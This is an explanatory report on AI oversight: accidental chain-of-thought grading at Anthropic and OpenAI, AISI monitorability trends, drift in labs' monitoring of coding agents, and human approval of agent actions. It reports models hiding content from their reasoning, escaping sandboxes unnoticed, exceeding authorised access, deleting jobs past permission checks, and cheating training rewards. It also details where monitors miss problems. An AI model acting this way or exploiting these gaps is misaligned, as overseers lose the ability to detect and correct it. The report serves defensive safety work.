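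Redwood argues that the small error should have led Anthropic to rework its process, at least for this type of fault. It guesses that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It estimates that one person should have been able to notice the larger fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that a process that caught most faulty tasks before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. Redwood calls its account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation, so these estimates could be far off. But even ten times the effort would be small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

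Redwood's larger concern is that similar mistakes will become more common as AI agents take over more development work. Agents that mainly try to do well on what someone might check could easily miss a fault that nobody is checking for.

Redwood also concedes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on written reasoning, so Redwood does not treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. Anthropic's text mostly supports the point about reliance. For example, it counts monitoring as only a weak reason to believe that Mythos Preview is not deliberately doing poor safety research. But Anthropic is moderately confident that its monitors would catch most of the dangerous actions it considers, partly because the model seems bad at keeping secrets out of its written reasoning. This argument would be weaker if grading had made the model better at keeping them out.

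The subject came up again in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, has a section headed "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

### OpenAI: a scan of past training runs

When Redwood criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for seemingly having kept its models' reasoning out of grading. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave, which suggested that nothing had taught them not to. OpenAI then disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake as Anthropic. It had built an automated system to detect when graders could see a model's reasoning, and the system found past training runs in which they could.

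Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the faulty grading covered 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI did not notice the errors during the affected training, and it released the resulting models. The new scan is the main safeguard against a repeat, and Redwood thinks it may solve this particular problem at OpenAI.

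OpenAI looked for harm in three ways:

- It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. They agreed about as often as two graders that were both blind to the reasoning but had slightly different instructions.
- It tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can identify what a model is doing, and found it fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI had introduced tests of this kind in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). For GPT-5.4 Instant it also reran the training and found the score unaffected. It did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
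- It ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. The amounts it tried did not change the properties it measured, and all but one of the experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the training of any affected released model had.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI that the errors were unlikely to have done substantial damage. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Most of the remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these tests to detect.

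The comparison of graders could have missed a small effect. Two blind graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time. If so, OpenAI could not have noticed a change in 1% of scores caused by seeing the reasoning. A change that small could still matter because the training was so large. Redwood supposes that it might have used ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). In that case, 1% of the 1.5% of affected episodes would come to 1.5 billion tokens, possibly enough to teach a model something. OpenAI treats the real scale as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with the actual figure.

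The monitorability score could have missed a narrow effect. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, or about 15 in every million episodes overall, and a grader that lowers the model's grade only in those. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Over time the model could learn not to mention the wish while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change. Redwood puts the chance that the grading led these models to suppress signs of such goals or other concerning thoughts at perhaps 3%. Even then, the models' reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but OpenAI would have lost early evidence of a bad motive, which is harder to replace than evidence of an attempt.

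The evidence is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. Redwood found the post very reasonable if the unstated details favour the company, but not at all convincing if OpenAI had reported selectively. It helped that OpenAI had shown Redwood a draft and answered its most important questions in the published version.

Google's figures do not establish what effect the exposure had at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's penalty was aimed at shortcuts, so it strongly discouraged the model from mentioning them. At the other two labs, the graders could see the reasoning but may have paid little attention to it. The most direct test for harm, as Google's result suggests, is to count the misbehaviour that a model does not mention, before and after the affected training.

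### How many episodes a lab would have to check

Redwood suggests that reading 100 random samples of the exact input to Anthropic's graders would probably have exposed the larger fault. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, the chance that n random checks include at least one affected episode is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 8% of cases, 100 random checks have a 1 − 0.92^100 chance of finding it, or about 99.98%. If a fault is rare and affects a fraction p of cases, a lab needs about 3 / p checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

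| Fault | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 checks find it | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, larger error | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| Fault in 1 of 10,000 episodes | 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The last row is the most favourable case for Anthropic's earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples. At one minute per check, 30,000 checks would take 500 hours. By the same formula, if 100 random checks find nothing, the lab can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 3% of episodes. The OpenAI error affected a share well below that limit.

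These figures assume that the checker recognises the fault. The checker has to look at what the grader received, because an ordinary transcript contains the reasoning whether or not the grader saw it. The checker also has to know that the grader should not see the reasoning. Redwood raises this point because miscommunication may have contributed to Anthropic's errors. A checker who recognised half of the affected episodes would still find the 8% fault 98% of the time, but one who thought the exposure was normal would never report it.

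The sample must also cover all parts of training. A lab that checked only coding tasks would have missed Anthropic's larger error, which affected other kinds of task. Whether a grader sees the reasoning usually depends on the code for a particular set of tasks, so faults tend to cluster by set, and checking a few episodes from every set will often work better than checking thousands at random.

Redwood also suggests concentrating some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 10,000 episodes overall but occurs only in the last 1% of training. It would then affect 1 in 100 episodes in that part, and checking about 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding it.

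### Changing the reasoning and nothing else

Redwood's other proposal is an automated test. A lab takes a random episode, changes the written reasoning but not the model's actions or answer, and runs the grader again. If the grader has no access to the reasoning, the score should stay the same. Some graders give slightly different scores to identical input, so the lab first has to measure this variation and then look for larger changes. The test can be repeated on tens of thousands of episodes, which makes it practical to search for a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 episodes.

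If a grader can see the reasoning, its score may not change when a sentence is reworded, but is more likely to change when an admission of cheating is added. A weak effect could still be hidden by normal variation in scores, as in OpenAI's comparison of graders. A lab could instead put a unique string of characters into the reasoning and search for it in everything the grader receives, which would detect access even when the score does not change.

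Neither test would catch the indirect ways training can change the reasoning. Models often learn from text that earlier models wrote, so they can pick up an earlier model's habit of leaving things out. Anthropic started Mythos Preview's training on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. The oldest of these models had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

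Grading only the final answers can also affect the reasoning, especially if a model does not clearly separate the two. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and that accidental grading of the reasoning is not the main cause. He points out that Claude sometimes thinks in its answer, which graders are supposed to read. Redwood therefore advises activists and lab staff not to focus too heavily on accidental grading.

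### Tracking the decline

Written reasoning may become less informative even if labs stop exposing it to graders by mistake. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two proxies for monitorability, how much a model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Better initial training on text and some changes to architecture increased how much models could do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as labs scale them up.

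The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had reached a similar conclusion about oversight in general. Its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and nonprofits. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The executive summary describes written reasoning as the most informative signal for monitoring at present. It considers watching only a model's actions useful but insufficient, and says methods that examine a model's internal activity are not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

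The experts disagreed about how oversight would decline, including whether developers will switch to models that reason entirely in internal states, with no readable text. Such a switch would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight all at once, whereas the other pressures could erode oversight gradually. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. But it warns that many of the properties these techniques depend on are not routinely tracked, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

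AISI then tracked several of these properties in its pre-release tests of new models. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) reported that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison solved problems that would take one about 6 minutes.

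Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told the models to leave the content out, so the result shows their ability to do so, not how often they do it in ordinary use.

A third test suggests that watching actions may not fully make up for the loss. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (environments meant to restrict what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The tested version had its safeguards switched off but still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most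 complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

In May, AISI advised developers to track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, design systems to preserve those properties, and develop alternatives in case they are lost. One way to track changes, which AISI used in its December tests, is to give successive models the same task and compare the results. A lab could also do this at intervals during training. OpenAI could look for damage from its grading errors partly because it had a monitorability score for the affected stages, whereas Anthropic could say only that it did not know how much its error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

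## Automated monitoring of a lab's own coding agents

Labs increasingly use their own models to write their software, and a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning is one of several controls on that work. Engineers assign the tasks, reviewers approve the code, and someone decides what the agents may do and how suspicious a transcript must look to raise an alert. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how this arrangement could stop working even if no part of it breaks.

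Coding agents matter to oversight because they can change the lab's own systems, potentially including the ones that train and test future models. The researchers count control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm. By that definition, a monitor that finds every problem may still be of little use if it finds them a week late.

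The paper describes a generic lab, pieced together from published safety policies, system cards, risk reports and laws, rather than a particular company. It assumes that the lab already has substantial safeguards, such as automated monitoring, restricted environments for at least some agents, and human review before code enters the shared codebase.

### What each method looks for

Some standard risk methods, such as fault trees, trace an accident back to the part that failed. They work less well for a gradual loss of control, which may have no failed part and no clear starting event. Carlucci and colleagues chose three methods that look at how the parts of a system interact.

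The first is Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which tests whether a plan is complete. The analyst takes a description of how a system should run and checks who operates each control, what it acts on and how the operator learns the result. The analysis produced about 50 findings. For example, the public documents name an executive role that can approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can withdraw that approval. They also don't specify who writes the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk that California's SB 53 requires. Labs may well have people in these jobs, but outsiders cannot check.

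An analyst using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) asks when a control action could be unsafe. An action can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or applied for too short or too long a time. Even if no component is broken, an order from safety staff to shut down an agent could arrive after the damage because the alert sat in a queue, or because the staff saw the alert at once but needed a sign-off.

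The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to find out whether everyday variation in work can add up to a bad outcome. The researchers modelled six activities, from assigning a task to setting the lab's policies. The decision to accept code depended on four of them at once: the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules, and the monitor's risk score. The study's four patterns of weakening all come from this third method.

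### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI reports that an advanced reasoning model monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, reviewing interactions about 30 minutes after they end. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI also reported that about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts went to people for further investigation over five months.

Anthropic's system filters out much more before anyone reads the output. Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors, each followed by a second stage of automated filtering. One monitor's second stage discards 95% of the initial flags and passes around 30 transcript summaries a week to a researcher. Carlucci and colleagues list it as a hazard in itself when only automated components decide what monitoring data a person sees. They recommend that labs also give people access to the unfiltered data.

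Half an hour is quick for a human organisation, but an agent that acts every ten seconds would take another 180 actions in that time. If the half hour starts only when a session ends, an action at the start of an eight-hour session would not be reviewed for more than eight hours.

By then, a reviewer may have approved the code, and the lab may already be running it. The risk score can still help the lab undo the damage, but it comes too late to inform the decision to accept the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without stopping the change from running, from an effective gate, which can stop it.

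Labs can build such gates for their riskiest work. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic deployed a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Using such a gate for all coding would be harder to justify, because every false alarm would interrupt someone's work.

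The same incidents show how long detection can take where monitoring is thin. The earliest occurred in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic acknowledged that its work on monitoring internal agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

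### Controls that loosen together

Suppose a lab's agents do useful work for several months without causing serious trouble. Engineers ask for exceptions to the permission rules and get them. The monitoring team deletes a rule that has never caught a real problem. The agents submit twice as much code, but the review requirements stay the same. After a model upgrade, nobody updates the agents' standing instructions.

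Each of these decisions can be sensible, but they respond to the same pressures (productivity, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agents), so they all tend to reduce the safety margin. Carlucci and colleagues call this correlated control drift. It undermines the usual reason for having several layers of defence, that one will catch what another misses.

If three independent layers of monitoring each miss 10% of problems, together they miss 1 in 1,000. If each layer loosens and its miss rate doubles to 20%, the combined rate rises eightfold, to 8 in 1,000. If the layers also come to miss the same problems, the combined rate could be as high as 200 in 1,000.

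The deleted rule may have been useful. A rule that detects attempts to copy a model out of the company should raise no flags for years if all goes well, so a lack of flags, like the zero flags from Anthropic's contractor chats, doesn't show whether it works.

Code review may not reveal the drift either, because reviewers look at one change at a time. Somebody has to look at all the exceptions together. The STECA analysis found that public documents describe the mechanisms that enforce a lab's policies but not who keeps the policies up to date.

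*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) describes an incident at Anthropic that resembles part of this pattern. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring did not cover any of these agents, so people discovered the problem from the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Outdated instructions and missing monitoring coincided here, but the account does not establish that the same pressures caused both.

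### A new model under an old monitor

In the second pattern, oversight can weaken suddenly when a lab replaces its model. The lab has tuned its monitor to the old model, including its typical mistakes and the kinds of task staff gave it. The new model may work for longer without help, use different tools or make less obvious mistakes, but the monitor's instructions and alert thresholds stay the same. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* describes the monitor as still grading the new model against the old one until someone updates the rules.

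The mismatch is most likely when staff get a model before the lab has finished testing it or adapted its monitors to it. That is also when the lab knows least about how the model behaves.

AISI's tests found that recent models were better at leaving things out of their reasoning and at escaping weak sandboxes unnoticed, which gives labs reason not to assume that detection will work as well on a new model. A new model isn't always harder to monitor, though. Its explanations might be more open than its predecessor's, or the lab might upgrade the monitor at the same time.

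### Agent-written code as the standard for agents

A coding agent reads the existing codebase to learn how to do its next task. If it wrote much of that codebase, it is learning partly from its own earlier work. Carlucci and colleagues describe a loop in which the agent writes code, a developer submits it, reviewers accept it, and the agent reads it as context for later work. Tests and documentation go through the same loop.

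Suppose an agent tends to treat a second permission check as redundant and leaves it out. A reviewer might object the first time. After fifty such changes have been merged, the tests pass without the check and the documentation describes the shorter version as normal. A reviewer who compares the next change with the surrounding code will see nothing unusual.

This could take months, and it doesn't require the agent to intend anything. Replacing the model may not help, because the new model will read the same code. Automated code review may not help much either if the reviewing model has the same blind spots.

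The researchers propose keeping evaluation criteria and monitoring tools independent of the system they evaluate. If an agent has influenced a test, the lab should stop relying on that test until someone can rebuild it from independent sources. In practice, a lab could maintain a small set of security tests that people write and agents cannot edit. Anthropic already runs tests that check whether a code change breaks certain security properties, but how well they protect against this pattern depends on who writes and maintains them.

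### Review anchored to the agent's explanation

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why. A reviewer who first reads that the agent "removed a duplicate check" may look at whether the code does that, rather than whether removing the check was safe. The agent may wrongly believe that the check was unnecessary, so this can happen without any deception.

Carlucci and colleagues think even a careful reviewer with plenty of time would be subject to this effect. Their claim depends on how people respond to automated advice in general. The effect makes the lab's last check on the code less independent than it looks.

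Explanations save reviewers time, and a mismatch between what a change is supposed to do and what it does is a useful warning sign, so removing the explanations would be a poor solution. A lab could instead measure their effect on reviewers by giving some reviewers the code before the explanation and comparing how many planted defects each group finds.

### How strong the evidence is

The four patterns are hypotheses. FRAM is a method for studying work as people actually do it, usually by observing it directly, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. They did not confirm that any of the patterns occurs at a lab, and they declined to rank them by likelihood or severity because they lacked the data.

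Other analysts might also have drawn the system differently and found other hazards. The researchers used language models to suggest candidate patterns and to generate about 250 scenarios for the STPA analysis, which a second instance then grouped into roughly 30 types. They checked this work themselves, but they warn that using the models may have skewed which possibilities they considered. They did drop a pattern in which agents leaked data through side effects, judging it unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed.

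FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately evaded its monitor would violate that assumption. The patterns therefore describe how oversight could weaken when no agent is trying to evade it, and a lab with a scheming model could be worse off than they suggest.

Only the labs have the records needed to answer most of these questions, so the researchers propose that labs disclose them in full to an auditor and publish summaries for the public.

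### Calculating end-to-end detection

A lab can combine its main measures into an estimate of how many real problems it catches and handles properly:

end-to-end detection = coverage × detection rate × share of flags correctly resolved

The last term is the share of correctly flagged problems that pass any later filters and lead to the right decision. The figures below are invented, but a change of model could cause a drop like the one they show.

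| | Coverage | Detection rate | Flags correctly resolved | End-to-end detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 99% | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| After the change | 95% | 70% | 75% | 50% |

The lab now misses 50 out of 100 real problems, up from 18. But no single measure has fallen by more than about a quarter, and coverage, the easiest to report, still looks excellent. Restoring coverage to 99% would raise the share of problems caught from 50% to only 52%, while restoring the detection rate to 92% would raise it to 66%.

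Labs know least about the last term. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty training environments (the tasks and scoring rules that a model trains on) in use longer than they should have been. It has not published how often this happened. Automated filters can also discard correct flags. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs. Anthropic's first-stage monitoring flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably filtered them out because it focuses on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic also said it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model.

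The formula works only if problems are as common in unmonitored traffic as in monitored traffic. If the 1% of traffic that a monitor misses contains 10% of the problems, the right figure for coverage is 90%, not 99%. This could easily happen, because unusual set-ups are harder to monitor and more likely to go wrong. The difference would matter even more if an agent could work out which of its actions the monitor would not see.

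The formula also does not include time. If the aim is to stop bad code before it runs, the lab should multiply the result by the share of cases it resolves in time. If that share is 60%, the 82% in the first row becomes 49%.

Repeated misbehaviour improves the odds. If each attempt has an independent chance E of being caught, the chance of catching at least one of k attempts is:

1 − (1 − E)^k

For three attempts, this gives over 99% when E is 82% and about 88% when E is 50%. Anthropic relies on an argument of this kind, since it expects that a model that attacked once would probably do so again. The weak point is the assumption that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. An agent that uses the same method three times may exploit the same blind spot each time, and then the chance of catching it is not much better than for a single attempt.

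### How monitors drift

A lab may replace the model that monitors its agents as well as the agents. In April, both of Anthropic's monitors for internal agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. By August, one ran on Opus 4.8, according to rud.is.

Anthropic had already changed that monitor once, by letting it reason in writing before reaching a verdict. The share of internal traffic it flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. But the 0.3% figure dates from early in Mythos Preview's internal use and the 1% figure from later, so the traffic may also have changed.

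Smaller changes can matter as much. Carlucci and colleagues expect that labs will relax alert thresholds to reduce false alarms, and that analysts who see mostly false alarms will start to expect them. Anthropic said it regularly updated its second-stage filters "without evaluating its effect on recall", the share of real problems that reach a person.

Adjusting the monitor's threshold won't fix every weakness. If the monitor and the agent are similar models, both may fail to recognise the same mistake, and a more sensitive setting won't help the monitor recognise it. A lab would need a different kind of monitor, or people who review some of the work without relying on the monitor.

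### When to test a monitor again

Carlucci and colleagues do not set a timetable for revalidation, but their patterns imply that a lab should test its monitoring again after certain events:

- before staff start using a new agent model
- after any change to the monitor's model, instructions or thresholds, or to the filters behind it
- when agents get new tools, permissions or kinds of work
- at regular intervals even if nothing seems to have changed, because small exceptions accumulate

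The lab needs two sets of test cases. The first is a fixed set of old transcripts with known problems, which the lab can use to measure the effect of changing the monitor. The second is a set of fresh examples from each new agent, which may fail in ways the old transcripts don't cover. The lab can collect these by, for instance, instructing the new agent to attempt sabotage in a controlled setting. Some cases from these sets should go all the way to a human decision, so that the test also covers the filters and reviewers that come after the first flag.

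GovAI complains that Anthropic does not publish how many simulated attacks survive its later filters, but Anthropic has published one small result. It inserted five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage of one monitor surfaced four of them. Five cases are too few to establish much. A filter that surfaced only 70% of real problems would still catch at least four out of five about 53% of the time. With 50 planted cases, a filter whose true rate had fallen to 70% would have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching 92% or more.

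Ordinary traffic is a poor source of test cases because it contains few defects. In Jarmak's example, a natural sample of 100 items includes only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Choosing 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items gives a much better estimate of that rate. The lab must then reweight the results to reflect how rare defects are in real traffic.

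A high agreement rate between a monitor and a human reviewer can also be misleading. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders agree on 90% of cases, but they would have agreed on 82% by chance because most cases are fine. Two graders that approved every case would agree 100% of the time without catching any problems.

Jarmak recommends recording with each verdict the versions of the checker and of what it tested, along with the environment in which the test ran. A lab can then see which validation results a model upgrade has made obsolete. Outside testers can add cases that the lab's staff did not think of. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed.

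If a monitor fails its new test, Carlucci and colleagues recommend improving the safeguards or restricting the model to work that the existing safeguards can cover. If review can't keep up with the agent, the lab can slow the agent down or hold back its output until review catches up. If harm has already occurred, they recommend halting the model, auditing everything it did while the safeguards were inadequate, and validating the safeguards before restarting it.

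These steps slow down a company that wants to use its best model immediately, but Anthropic has done something similar with its training environments. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new check before returning to training. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

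## People who approve an AI agent's actions

A permission prompt can stop a problem before it happens, while monitors that read transcripts usually find it after the agent has acted. Before running a command, the agent shows it to a person and waits for them to approve or reject it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began moving most subscribers to an automatic check. The company has published data on how people respond to the prompts. Most of these people are customers, but a lab's own engineers do the same task when they supervise agents.

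### What users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they are evidently willing to say no. But users would reject plans more often than commands even if they read everything, because most commands are routine and safe, while people often have opinions about how to do a job.

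Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of these rules covered either every shell command or programs such as Python that can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. The approval rate leaves out actions that run without a prompt, so it covers a shrinking share of what the agent does.

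To find out whether people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

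The testers had none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different people. Unless the timing of that command was random, the testers who had got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, 17% is a poor result for the reviewers who had seen the fewest prompts.

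Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The published counts suggest that requiring human approval as well would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. People caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The comparison is with people who click through prompts, not with careful reviewers. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic said then that its automatic mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action.

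### Less scrutiny, or a different kind

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

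The rise in automatic approval could mean that people get used to an agent that rarely causes trouble and stop checking its work. Anthropic favors another explanation, that experienced users supervise differently. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

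A rising interruption rate can come partly from impatience, so it doesn't prove that users are paying closer attention. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, which suggests that they were paying attention. In 17%, they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

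The share of turns that users interrupt can rise while interruptions per action fall. Suppose a new user's turn contains 10 actions and an experienced user's contains 30. If new users interrupt 5% of their turns and experienced users interrupt 9%, that is one interruption per 200 actions for new users and one per 333 for experienced users. Experienced users would interrupt 40% less often per action, even though their published rate is nearly double. The published rate also doesn't count commands that new users reject at the prompt.

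Experienced users were heavy users, who may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

Anthropic could separate the two readings with data of several kinds:

- the share of planted dangerous actions that users stop in time when Claude runs without approvals, by level of experience
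- how long users take to interrupt after an action that later turns out to be harmful
- rejections and interruptions per action, for the same people over time and on tasks of similar difficulty
- whether users have the agent's output on screen while it works

If experienced users stop more of the planted actions than new users reject at the prompt, the experienced users have found a better way to supervise, but if they stop almost none, they have mostly stopped supervising. The test with paid testers measured only responses to prompts, so it doesn't show which is true. It suggests, though, that people who turn the prompts off lose less protection than the prompts appear to offer.

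### What a 98% approval rate can mean

Let p be the share of commands that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous commands that a reviewer rejects, and f the share of harmless commands that the reviewer rejects. Then:

approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

Very different reviewers can arrive at the same rate. Each of these invented reviewers sees 10,000 commands and approves 98% of them:

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands | Dangerous, rejected | Harmless, rejected | Detection rate |
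|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects exactly the dangerous commands | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| Rejects one command in 50 at random | 200 | 4 | 196 | 2% |
| Catches all danger, also objects to style | 10 | 10 | 190 | 100% |
| Objects only to style | 10 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

A change in the approval rate is not much more informative. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who goes from catching all of them to catching none raises the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Weaker detection could explain the whole rise from 93% to 97% only if at least 4% of commands were dangerous, which is unlikely. Most of the rise probably comes from users rejecting fewer harmless commands, perhaps because they have become less attentive or because Claude has become better at proposing what they want.

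### Fatigue and overload

Fatigue builds up over a shift and lifts after a rest. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is consistent with fatigue if it is a real decline within sessions, but boredom or growing trust over the session could produce the same pattern.

An overloaded reviewer has, from the start, more work than anyone could check in the time available. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about working out where the AI was weak and concentrating on those answers.

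If a proper check takes two minutes, one reviewer can do at most 240 in an eight-hour day. When an agent submits 1,000 actions a day, more than three quarters of them will not get a proper check, however rested or motivated the reviewer is. Sending the reviewer fewer actions would reduce that share.

### Automation bias

A person who is rested and has plenty of time can still follow a wrong suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

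*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then received an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. The researchers put the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560).

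Time pressure did not change that rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This is some evidence that automation bias and overload are separate problems, but the researchers had too little usable data for formal tests and relied on descriptive statistics.

The 7% also depends on how often the AI was wrong, because people can only adopt errors that the AI makes. In a randomised trial of an AI for reading lung tissue, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%) met a strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so the harm rate among those was 10%. Similarly, a lab with an accurate monitor could see little harm from reviewers who defer to it far too much, until the monitor drifts and makes more mistakes.

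Bias can also affect people's actions more than their stated judgments. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that they still put in the right diagnostic category, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI. A lab that asks its reviewers only whether a transcript looks suspicious could miss this effect, so it should also record whether they stop the agent.

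### Loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator gets less practice and knows less about the current situation. Machines tend to fail in rare and difficult cases, so automation leaves operators poorly prepared when they most need to step in.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer who has approved database commands for a year without writing any may no longer notice when one deletes too much. Some users may never have had the skill, because they started using agents before they learned the task.

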